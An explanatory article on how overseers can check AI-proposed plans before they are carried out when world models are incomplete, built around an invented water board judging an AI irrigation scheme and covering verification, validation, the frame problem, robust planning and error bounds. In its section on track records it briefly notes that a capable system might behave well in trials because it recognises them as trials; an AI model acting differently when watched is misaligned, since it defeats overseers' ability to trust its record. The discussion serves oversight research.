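# Imperfect world models and the difficulty of checking plans before they are carried out

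## What it means to check a plan before it is carried out

Checking a plan means deciding, before anyone acts on it, whether it should go ahead. Building authorities do this for bridges, ethics committees do it for drug trials, and people who use AI systems now do it for plans that a machine has written. Planners choose a plan by predicting its consequences. Checkers have to predict them too, and both rely on models of the world that leave things out. A further worry with AI systems is that the planner may come to predict far better than the people who approve or reject its plans, who may then be unable to spot the mistakes it still makes.

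### The valley and its water board

An invented example, with illustrative numbers, helps define the terms. In a valley, 300 farms get river water through 40 kilometres of old earth canals that leak badly. The water board, which has five elected members and one staff engineer, asks an AI system how to get more water to the fields. The system proposes a weir (a low dam) across the river, concrete lining for the canals, and motorised gates that a computer program opens and shuts according to the river level and soil moisture. It predicts that the fields will get a quarter more water within three years. The board must approve or reject the plan before construction begins.

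The AI system is the *planner*, the person or system that proposes a plan. The board is the *overseer*, the person, group or system that must approve or reject the plan before anyone carries it out. A *plan* is a proposed sequence of actions, which may include instructions that depend on what happens, such as shutting the upper gates if the river drops below a certain mark. A *policy* is a complete rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations and actions. The gate program is a policy because it has a response to any sequence of readings, including those no engineer has looked at. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy in nearly the same way but lets the rule give probabilities over actions, with a fixed choice as a special case.

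The *outcome* is what happens to the valley's harvests, river and wells once the scheme is running. It is distinct from the actions and the intention behind them. The difference matters here because the villages drink from shallow wells, which water leaking from the canals helps to keep full. Lining the canals may lower the water in those wells, but the proposal does not mention wells.

A *world model* is whatever an agent uses to predict the results of an action. It can be a set of equations, a trained neural network or the board's own spreadsheet of the valley's water. Elsewhere, people now use the term for video generators, physics simulators and robot planners. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. According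 to Zhu, a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose.

An AI system can have a world model without having a separate component for it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently diverse set of goals, with a bounded shortfall in performance, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers an approximation of this model from the agent's policy. The approximation becomes more accurate as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals.

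### What the board has to find out

What will the contractors and the gate program do? What will follow from it? And is that good?

In principle, the board can work out from the documents which actions the plan involves. The weir and the lining are listed, and the gate program's code is available to read, though checking it takes longer because it branches. But no document shows what will happen as a result, because that depends on the gravel under the canals, the next decade's rain, and what 300 farmers do once water is plentiful.

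People may disagree about whether the result is good. An upstream grower might accept lower water levels in the wells for a bigger crop, and a village might not. Work on plan checking mostly assumes agreement about this so that it can study prediction separately. Jilk (2016) makes the assumption openly in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, while granting that reaching such agreement is itself extremely difficult. Even a board whose members want exactly the same things still has to predict whether the scheme would deliver them, and an imperfect world model can make that prediction wrong.

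### Intentions, actions and consequences

Checking a plan includes what engineers call *verification*, which is checking that actions satisfy a stated rule, and *validation*, which is checking that satisfying the rule would produce the outcomes people want. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give the customary question for each, "Did I build the system right?" for verification and "Did I build the right system?" for validation. In the sequence described in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), developers specify the properties they want and validate that those properties are desirable before they build the system and verify it.

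Suppose the board requires the weir to let two cubic metres of water a second pass downstream at all times. The engineer can verify that the gate program follows this rule by reading the code. Validation means checking whether that flow is enough for the lower farms and the fish, which the engineer cannot do by reading the code.

Russell and colleagues also describe a successful verification as a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified agent can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. The proof about the gates, for example, might assume accurate river gauges, which would be false if silt blocked one. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.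 They add that nobody can verify the specification itself, since "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

Jilk wrote partly in response to this research programme. He objects to its "language of certainty", words like "ensure" and "prove", and he thinks the literature on AI safety conflates an agent's intentions, its actions and the consequences of those actions. In his formalism, an agent and its environment take turns, and the agent's policy determines each action from the history so far. A rule book is the set of histories that count as Good. He calls this set a deontology, after the kind of ethics that judges actions by rules, and requires that an agent with a Good history always has a permitted action left. Verifying an agent means showing that, from any Good history, it always chooses an action that keeps the history Good.

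Jilk proves that no general automatic procedure can decide this for every agent. A person could still prove it by hand for a particular agent. An easier option is what he calls a deontological governor, a filter between the agent and its motors that passes only the actions the rule book allows. In the valley, this would be a lock on the gates. Jilk thinks such a filter would be fairly easy to build once somebody has a computable rule book. But this kind of verification covers only the agent's actions, so checking their results requires validation.

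Some methods verify only an agent's decisions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) deals with machines such as satellites and cars with adaptive cruise control, in which a separate component makes the high-level decisions. The usual safety property is □¬bad, which means that at every future moment, nothing bad happens. The paper replaces it with □B¬bad, which means that at every future moment, the agent believes that nothing bad happens. This makes the proof far easier because nobody has to model the real world in detail, but the paper states that the guarantee does not cover the system's external effects.

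Jilk, responding to a companion article from the same group, objects that this method verifies only intentions. His limiting case is a component that can output only "Good" or "Bad" and is built to always output "Good". Its intentions are provably good, but the proof is worthless because the rest of the machine determines what happens. The example is a caricature of Dennis and colleagues' method, which does check real decision logic. Still, a program that never opens an irrigation gate when it believes the field will flood would pass their test, and it could still flood the field if the moisture sensor were broken. In its specification for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) treats a similar gap as an ordinary hazard, since an assistant can understand the task and still make a mistake in execution, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine.

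### Does validation need a complete model?

Jilk's main argument starts from the premise that people care about outcomes. A rule book protects outcomes only if somebody has worked backwards from them to the actions that cause or prevent them, which requires a model of the world. Even the best models, those of physics and chemistry, are incomplete. Where physicists do have the equations, as for three bodies moving under one another's gravity, chaos and the lack of a general solution limit how far ahead anyone can calculate. An agent that deals with people also needs models of psychology and society, which are much less accurate. For example, a model that covers only pipes and soil would miss that farmers who get a quarter more water may switch to crops that need more of it.

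He concludes that validation requires "successful and complete models of the world". Absolute guarantees of good outcomes are therefore impossible, and even some confidence requires strong restrictions on what the agent can do and where it operates. In his view, restricting the agent does not restore the guarantee, because nobody can tell whether a restriction has loopholes without full knowledge of consequences. For example, if the rule "never kill a human" is written as a list of forbidden methods, the list will always miss some. A rule against causing a death covers every method, but what it forbids depends on what counts as a cause.

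The argument does rule out certainty. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, reached the same conclusion about groundwater models, which the water board would need for its wells. (They apply both words to models rather than plans, and by "verify" they mean showing that a model is true.) Such a model needs figures for the porosity of the ground and how easily water moves through it, and the measurements never cover the whole area. Two wrong assumptions may cancel out, so a faulty model can fit the data. A good fit with the past is also weak evidence about the future. The paper cites a review of five studies that checked earlier groundwater predictions against what happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately.

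The argument does not show, however, that well-founded confidence requires a complete model. Oreskes and colleagues themselves accept that observations can confirm a model by degrees, and more strongly as they grow in number and variety. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) replaces completeness with adequacy for a purpose. A model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. The board needs to know whether the water in the wells will stay above the pumps, which does not require knowing the yield of every field. If the predicted margin is five metres (again an invented figure), a crude model that is reliably right to within one metre is good enough.

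Parker's running example is a water model that Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2014 and used to screen and rank policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of the century. Nobody could test it directly, since at most one of the climate scenarios it covers will happen. The modellers ran it on past years to see whether it correctly placed water levels in a key set of lakes above or below the thresholds for serious damage. They also compared it with more complex models and checked whether experts and stakeholders found its responses plausible, for example its response to changes in the dikes. They judged it good enough for ranking policies, but Parker observes that they did not explain why passing these particular checks was sufficient. In a later handbook chapter, also called *Model Evaluation*, Parker accepts that confident conclusions about a model's quality are sometimes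 hard to reach, partly because observations are limited and models can be opaque.

Safety engineers build confidence in a related way. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for how to argue that a system is fit for use, bases confidence on how many potential reasons for doubt the assessors have considered and dealt with, and on how serious those were. The water board could list drought, blocked gauges and crops that need more water, and look into each. But if nobody thinks of the wells, the board could resolve every doubt on its list and still miss that problem.

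Jilk's argument therefore rules out proof but leaves room for confidence, at least where the purpose is narrow and past cases resemble the new one. He concedes much of this. He thinks limited forms of verification and validation are useful in narrow, regulated domains, and that they might give some confidence, though probably not much, that one approach to general AI is safer than another. How far confidence can extend beyond such domains is still in dispute, and Parker's account gives Jilk some support on this point. She points out that a model's success at simulating how material disperses over simple terrain only weakly supports using it for complex terrain. An AI planner with few constraints may propose schemes of a kind nobody has built, and the board would then have few past cases to go on.

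### Safe plan identification

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made plan checking part of a larger design problem. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe plan identification and verification*, considers a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited jobs for its users instead of pursuing open-ended goals. The users give it examples, answers to its queries and instructions. The problem is how to do this so that

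- (a) the AGI can identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task,
- (b) it can generate an okay plan for reaching some such outcome without bad side effects, and
- (c) the user can verify, through further questions, that the plan actually is okay.

In the valley, (a) means that the system understands its job as getting water to the fields, not producing high readings on the flow meters. In *Task identification problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) treats this part as mainly a communication problem. Part (b) requires the system to leave the wells alone even though nobody mentioned them. Part (c) is the board's own task, and "verify" there also covers validation.

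The standard throughout is "okay", which is much lower than "best". The AGI needs only some idea of the kind of results its users would accept, much as Parker's modeller needs only a model that will do the job. Part (c) is also separate from (b), because a perfectly safe irrigation scheme still fails (c) if the board cannot tell it from a dangerous one. Yudkowsky has since argued that people cannot learn the consequences of an advanced system's outputs by inspecting them, which would leave (c) unsolved for the most ambitious plans.

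Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists the ability to query users before and during the task as an advantage of a Task AGI. This advantage depends on the system recognising ambiguities. For example, a planner whose world model has no link between canals and wells has no reason to ask about wells.

### Other grounds for trusting the planner

The board could gain confidence in the scheme by reading it, by understanding how the system reasons, or by looking at the system's track record.

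Plan review is attractive because, if it works, a board can approve a sound plan whatever the planner's motives. This is harder when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A board that approves the plan "build a trial canal, study the results, then design the rest" also approves decisions the planner has not yet made, so it is relying more on trust in the planner than on the plan itself.

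Understanding the reasoning would mean knowing which possibilities the system considered and why it chose this plan, well enough to be sure, for example, that it never treated the villages' groundwater as an expendable reserve. Such knowledge is hard to get because developers train current AI systems instead of assembling them from parts they understand. It also wouldn't close Jilk's gap, because it would be knowledge of the system's intentions. A system with faultless aims whose world model left out seepage would still lower the water in the wells.

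The great strength of a track record is that it is evidence about outcomes. If the system has designed forty schemes elsewhere and the wells held in all of them, the board has learned something it could not get from the documents. But this evidence applies only to the extent that this valley resembles the others, and the board needs a model of both to judge the resemblance. Some actions have no safe small version that could be used to build a record. A capable system might also behave well in trials because it can tell that they are trials. A sensible board would combine the three, for instance by finding out where the system's earlier predictions failed and reading the new scheme most closely at those points.

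### When nobody can undo the action

Checking beforehand matters most when the action is irreversible, such as laying forty kilometres of concrete. It matters less when the board changes gate timings, because if a field dries out, the board can restore the old timings within the week and will have learned from the result what it failed to predict.

In economics, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment is called quasi-option value, according to the OECD, which credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, both in 1974. It applies where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Suppose that lining the canals gains the valley 20 million if the wells hold and loses it 10 million if they fail, at even odds. Going ahead now is worth 5 million on average. Suppose also that a year of test drilling would show whether the wells will hold,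 and that the delay would cost 2 million. The board would then line the canals only if the wells were going to hold, so waiting is worth 10 million on average, minus the 2 million cost of the delay, or 8 million. Waiting has no advantage if the board would learn nothing from the drilling, or if it could remove the concrete at no cost before any harm occurred.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its guidance for its Claude models, where the weight a model should give a potential harm depends partly on how reversible the harm is. Anthropic also warns the models against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe. Delay isn't automatically safe for the water board either, because the canals keep leaking during each year it spends on further study.

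## Ways a model of the world can be wrong

A board that orders test drilling already suspects a problem with the wells. But a planner may never suspect other mistakes in its model, and different kinds of mistake need different remedies.

A wrong *parameter* (a number in the model) is the easiest error to fix. Suppose that all the extra water comes from lining the canals, and that in the AI system's model the canals lose 20% of the water they carry. By that figure, stopping the loss would give the fields 25% more water. If the canals really lose only 10%, the fields would get about 11% more. The model already includes this number, so a few weeks of flow measurements would correct it. Those measurements would not help with a *missing variable* such as groundwater. A model that leaves out groundwater can't predict what will happen to the wells, even if its figure for canal losses is exact.

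The model can also describe actions badly. It may omit a *precondition*, which is something that must be true for an action to work. For example, a motorised gate shuts only if no driftwood has jammed in its frame. The model may also omit a *side effect*. A weir traps gravel, and without fresh gravel the river may scour away its bed under a bridge downstream.

Another mistake is to take a *correlation for a cause*. Records might show that farms with more water have bigger harvests. The water may be the reason, or the farms nearest the river may have both more water and better soil. If the soil is the reason, sending water to the other farms would help them much less than the records suggest. More records of the same kind may not settle the question. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that even complete knowledge of how two quantities vary together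 does not generally reveal which causes which. Finding the cause takes further assumptions or an intervention, such as giving a few of the drier farms extra water for a season.

Finally, the model may be unable to represent the true valley. Suppose the model treats the ground as uniform gravel, but the canals run over limestone, where water drains into caves and comes out at distant springs. No seepage rate will make the model fit. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true world is among the possibilities the model can represent. A missing variable often breaks this assumption too, so the kinds of error overlap.

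### Why no list of conditions is complete

Early AI researchers ran into several of these problems when they tried to write down common sense in logic. Their planning programs stored the preconditions and effects of each action, then deduced whether a sequence of actions would reach a goal.

The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), explains why the list of preconditions for an action never ends. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of more requirements, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply, a difficulty known as the *qualification problem*. McCarthy illustrates it with a man trying to solve a puzzle about getting six people across a river in a two-seat boat. When the man hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak. After the puzzle-setter rules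 that out, the man suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

The *ramification problem* is a similar difficulty with indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a person who walks into a room and also brings a shirt into it. It also describes a suitcase that is open only when both its locks are open, so the effect of releasing one lock depends on the other. Similarly, lining a canal lowers a well only if the well draws on canal water. Any list of effects would need to cover every circumstance that could change them.

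The *frame problem* concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a program with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program cannot deduce that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. A programmer could add a statement for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N statements, or nearly 10,000 for a modest model with 50 actions and 200 properties.

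Researchers responded with default reasoning. McCarthy's method, circumscription, lets a program conclude that nothing will stop the boat unless its facts imply that something will. For the frame problem, the default is that a property stays the same unless there is evidence of a change. This took years to get working, partly because of cases like the Yale shooting problem, a famous counterexample in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a turkey. We expect the turkey to die, which breaks the default once. But the default is also broken only once if the gun unloads itself during the wait and the turkey lives, so a simple default logic cannot choose between the two outcomes. Later systems handle such cases, and according to the encyclopedia, the technical frame problem is more or less solved.

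These defaults settle what a program concludes when a list runs out, but they do not add the missing entries. Suppose the planner's model includes the water level in the wells but has no link between wells and canals. By default, it will predict that the wells stay as full as they are now. The forecast is definite, and the board could not tell from it alone that the model is missing a link. McCarthy accepts that such conclusions are correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. How anyone could know that they have done so is a wider problem, which philosophers also call the frame problem. Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action. A trained neural network has no lists of this kind, but it can still miss a connection that was not evident in its training data.

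McCarthy also doubted that probabilities would help. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely they are. The water board could still assign a 10% chance to "something nobody has thought of". That would give it a reason for a wider safety margin, but the engineer couldn't use it to decide where to drill.

### Plan robustness

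People who build a model often know roughly where it is weak. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, propose that the builders mark these places by listing *possible* preconditions and effects alongside the known ones. Each possible item is either real or not, so K items give 2^K ways to complete the model. The method assumes that one of these completions matches the true world.

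Their example uses abstract symbols, but a gate and a pump can illustrate it. The goal is to get water onto a field. The canal already holds water, and the gate's control cabinet is damp. The plan is to open the gate and then run the pump. Opening the gate waters the field and adds water to the canal, but it may require a dry cabinet. Running the pump requires water in the canal, and it may water the field and may also splash the cabinet. If an action's preconditions are not met, nothing happens and the plan moves on to the next step. Each of the three uncertain conditions can be true or false, so the model has eight possible completions.

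| Completion | Gate needs a dry cabinet | Pump waters the field | Pump wets the cabinet | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | succeeds |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | succeeds |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | fails |
| 4 | yes | no | no | fails |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | succeeds |
| 6 | no | yes | no | succeeds |
| 7 | no | no | yes | succeeds |
| 8 | no | no | no | succeeds |

In completions 5 to 8, the gate opens and waters the field. In 1 and 2, the gate stays shut, but the pump waters the field. In 3 and 4, neither the gate nor the pump waters the field.

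The *robustness* of a plan is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches its goal:

R(plan) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over every completion Dᵢ in which the plan succeeds.

If all eight completions are equally likely, the robustness is 6/8, or 0.75. Suppose instead that the modeller is 90% sure that the gate needs a dry cabinet. Completions 1 and 2 then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 each, and completions 5 to 8 have 0.025 each, so the robustness falls to 0.55. Robustness also depends on what happens after a failed step. If one failed action ruins the whole plan, completions 1 and 2 also fail, and the robustness is 0.5 with equal probabilities or 0.1 if the modeller is 90% sure.

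These probabilities describe ignorance about a fixed fact. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose gripper may have a fault that stops it lifting heavy balls. Trying again would help if the failures were random, but if the gripper has the fault, the robot will fail with every heavy ball. Likewise, if the pump's pipe doesn't reach the field, the field will stay dry however many times the pump is run.

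Robustness lets a board compare plans and see which doubts are worth investigating, although calculating it for a large model can take a lot of computation. In the example, wetting the cabinet does not affect success because the goal does not include keeping it dry, so by this measure the board need not investigate whether the pump will wet it. A plan could therefore have a robustness of 1 and still ruin the cabinet, or the wells, in every completion.

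The measure also leaves out any world that is not among the eight, such as one where the ditch that feeds the field has collapsed and the field stays dry even though the gate opens and the pump runs. Suppose the board puts the chance that the truth lies outside the list at 0.2 and has no idea how the plan would do there. The overall chance of success is then between 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Even if a plan worked in all eight worlds, the board could count on only a 0.8 chance of success. The board has to guess the 0.2, because the model cannot supply it. Preparing for the worst of the eight worlds, instead of averaging over them, also leaves out the worlds that are not on the list.

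Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020), in *Domain Concretization from Examples*, look for gaps in a model that nobody has marked. In their example, a robot learns to deliver objects from a 3D printer by watching a human teacher, who cools freshly printed objects before delivering them. The robot's model does not include temperature, so the cooling is a wasted step according to that model, which is a sign that the model lacks something. Their algorithm searches for the smallest additions to the model that would make the teacher's behaviour optimal, then looks for a plan that works in as many of the resulting models as possible. They tested it on planning problems from which they had removed features, and the resulting plans succeeded more often with little increase in plan cost.

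The board could look for similar clues. Perhaps an old canal keeper has always run water through the upper canal in winter, when no crop needs it. In the planner's model this is waste, but it may refill the wells. The method is limited because it assumes that the teacher's model is complete and that the teacher acts optimally. It also finds nothing when the teacher's behaviour matches what the incomplete model recommends.

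### An agent inside its world

A powerful enough planner might try to avoid all such gaps by considering every possible world. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, comes close to doing this. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), so that simpler worlds count for more. It discards programs whose output doesn't match its observations, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because it is uncomputable.

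*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game who can hold the whole game in mind and never has to think about the player. A real agent is part of the world it models. To model that world in every detail, it would have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model alone would need to be as big as the whole agent.

AIXI also misses some possibilities because it treats itself as outside its environment. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it assumes that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. A gate controller that made this assumption could not allow for a flood that reached its computer and corrupted the program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how AIXI considers only computable environments, although a world containing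 a second AIXI is not computable. The true world would be missing from the environments the first agent considers, and any analysis that assumes realizability would no longer apply.

Some guarantees about prediction hold even without realizability. A Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to several hypotheses and raises the probabilities of those that predict well. A forecaster can be scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a hypothesis starts with probability p, the reasoner's total score will never be more than log(1/p) below that hypothesis's score. For eight models that start out equally likely, the gap is at most three bits, however long the forecasting goes on and whether or not any of the eight is true. But this only compares the reasoner with the best of its own models, which may still predict poorly.

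Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong. The reasoner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever. Events it rates 90% likely may happen more or less often than that. Its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be far off, and it may fail to find out what causes what. The optimality results they describe for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

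A model that fits inside an agent can still be useful. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent smaller than its world might have an exactly correct description of that world, such as the laws of physics and a starting state, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. A model can also be adequate for a purpose, in Parker's sense, without being complete. But the board can't assume that one of the planner's hypotheses describes the valley correctly and that enough data will eventually identify it.

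### When people react to a prediction

A model that predicts what farmers will do can be wrong because farmers, unlike gravel, can read a plan and change what they do. Demski and Garrabrant give an extreme example in which someone has to map the final route of a road still under construction. No map can be accurate, because the builders will see it and deliberately build a different route.

The sociologist Robert Merton described a milder version in 1936. Marx had predicted that workers would grow poorer. Socialists spread the message, workers organised, and their bargaining power slowed the decline. Merton later described the reverse, the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a false rumour that a bank is failing can lead its customers to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

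In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection to the models that governments used to compare policies. Those models relied on patterns in past behaviour, such as how much people saved. These patterns depended partly on the policies people expected, so a new policy could change the patterns used to evaluate it. Economists call this the Lucas critique. It also applies to the valley, where the planner may have learned from twenty years of records how much water farmers take at each river level. The farmers took those amounts when the supply was unreliable. Once the gates deliver water on schedule, some farmers may switch to crops that need more water, which would make the old figures inaccurate.

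A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the valley would have 20% of its water to spare if nobody changed their habits, and that farmers use another 1% of the water for each percentage point of surplus the board forecasts. A forecast of 20% would then leave no surplus, but a forecast of 10% would come true. But to find the 10% figure, the board needs an accurate model of how farmers react.

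This would not work against the road builders, who can falsify any definite forecast. Game theorists handle such conflicts with probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability one third gives the opponent no pattern to exploit. Demski and Garrabrant object that this solution assumes the players already know what their world is like, when a real agent would have to learn it.

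### Do capable agents need a world model?

Errors in world models would matter less if capable agents could do without such models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can act intelligently without an internal one. A gate that opens whenever the soil is dry works this way. Developers have since trained many AI systems that perform a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model. But *General agents contain world models* proves that agents able to reach diverse enough goals must have learned one anyway. An older theorem, also from Google DeepMind, covers agents that adapt to new surroundings.

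Richens and Everitt study agents that still make good decisions after their surroundings change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the new patients to relearn the job. An agent's *regret* is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. If an agent has zero regret under every change in a large set, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its score. If its regret is at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate and may omit weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

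The theorem requires the set of changes to include shifts in every variable and random mixtures of these shifts. It also requires the best decision to depend on the state of the environment, and it excludes a few finely tuned environments. For simplicity, Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which fits diagnosis better than treatment. They expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect it.

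*General agents contain world models* deals with agents whose actions change their environment, and tests them on new goals instead of new surroundings. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to some next state never changes. Each goal is a chain of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such chains. The agent's chance of achieving any of these goals must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

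|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose somebody wants to know how often opening the upper gate wets the lower field. They give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the field gets wet at most 20 times over the next 50 openings, or it gets wet more than 20 times. Each option requires a different first action. A competent agent will aim for the more likely option, so its first action shows which one that is. Repeating the question with other thresholds shows where the agent switches, and so roughly how often the field gets wet.

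The bound is weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an event with a probability of 0.5, and at most about 0.015 for an event with a probability of 0.01. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating a once-in-a-century flood as impossible. The paper also proves that an agent need not have learned anything about these probabilities if it only has to bring about the right state immediately after its first action, so Brooks's view holds for some simple reactive agents.

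In an experiment with a randomly generated environment of 20 states and 5 actions, researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The researchers still recovered models with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer chains of sub-goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. The result covers even an agent whose observations give it no information. Because the goals refer to the true state of the world, the agent must know the odds to choose well, even if it can never tell whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing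 the underlying world. A planner trained only to produce good readings on flow meters would be closer to this second case.

The theorems answer the objection for agents that can pursue many long-term goals, as a general-purpose planner would, but they do not show that the planner is right about the wells. Richens and Everitt's result covers only variables that influence the agent's score. If the score is the amount of water reaching the fields, the level in the wells may have no influence on it. The later theorem covers the wells only if the agent is also good at goals that involve them. It also assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state, which excludes irreversible actions, and that probabilities are fixed, which excludes farmers changing their habits.

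*General agents contain world models* concludes that where an accurate model is infeasible to learn, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at new long-term tasks. The paper also suggests that overseers could extract a capable agent's model and use it to make the agent safer. If the agent acts consistently on mistaken beliefs, the extracted model will contain them. The board could then look for a link between canals and wells in the planner's model before approving the scheme. The paper leaves scalable extraction methods to future research.

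## How prediction errors grow with the length of a plan

Suppose the board has examined the planner's model and found it nearly right about how the valley changes from one month to the next. The scheme will run for decades, so the planner has to chain hundreds of monthly predictions, each starting from the result of the one before. Small monthly errors can make the final forecast badly wrong. The size of the final error depends on the length of the chain and on whether the valley amplifies or dampens errors.

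### A bound on the error after T steps

The basic bound uses *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two forecasts give the same event. Suppose the model gives the water in the wells a 20% chance of rising next month, a 50% chance of holding steady and a 30% chance of falling, while the true chances are 20%, 40% and 40%. (All the valley's numbers in this section are illustrative.) The total variation is 0.1 because the largest difference for any event is ten percentage points.

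The two forecasts also overlap. Taking the smaller probability for each outcome and adding these up gives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9, which is 1 minus the total variation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this overlap to follow the error through time. Suppose that in every state of the valley, and for every action, the model's one-month forecast is within e of the truth. After one month, the model and the truth share at least 1 − e of their probability. From any state in that shared part, they again agree on at least 1 − e of what comes next, so after two months they share at least (1 − e)². Continuing in this way gives

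total variation after T steps ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T.

If e is 0.01, the error can reach about 0.10 after 10 months and 0.63 after 100. So if the model predicts a 2% chance of dry wells, the true chance could be almost 12% after 10 months and about 65% after 100.

In the worst case, the model treats a possible failure as impossible. If the wells have a 1% chance each month of failing for good, the true chance that they have failed after 100 months is 63%, but the model's estimate is still zero.

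The bound holds only if e covers every state the valley could reach, including droughts the model's builders never saw. A low average error on past data doesn't guarantee this. The model and the valley must also have the same possible states, and the next state must depend only on the present state and the action. A model that omits groundwater breaks the last condition, because groundwater also affects the next state.

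### The simulation lemma

The board may care less about any one event than about the scheme's total benefit over the years. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in that total. It supposes that a policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In every state, the model's rewards may be wrong by up to r, and its one-step predictions by up to e in total variation. If V is the policy's true value and V̂ is its value in the model, then

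|V − V̂| ≤ r / (1 − γ) + γe / (1 − γ)².

A wrong reward costs something only at the step where it occurs. A wrong prediction can spoil every later reward as well, which is why 1 − γ is squared in that term. Lobel and Parr prove a tighter version:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − r) / (1 − γ(1 − e)).

With perfect rewards (r = 0) and e = 0.01, the two versions give these limits:

| Discount factor per month | Largest possible value | Original bound | Tighter bound |
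|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that scores 7 in the model has a true value between 6.1 and 7.9, a range narrow enough to be useful. At 0.999, the original bound is vacuous because it allows an error ten times the largest possible value. The tighter bound never exceeds that maximum, but an error of up to 909 out of 1,000 would not help the board much either. A monthly factor of 0.9 is less realistic, however, because a benefit a year away would count for only 28% of one today, and few public bodies would plan canals on that basis. A monthly factor of 0.999 discounts the future by about 1.2% a year.

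Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace an additional share e of its probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. Their bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, which they show with a world of two states. In one state the reward is 1 at every step, and in the other it is 0 forever. The model and the true world differ in whether there is a small chance of moving from the first state to the second. This example has the same structure as the wells that fail permanently.

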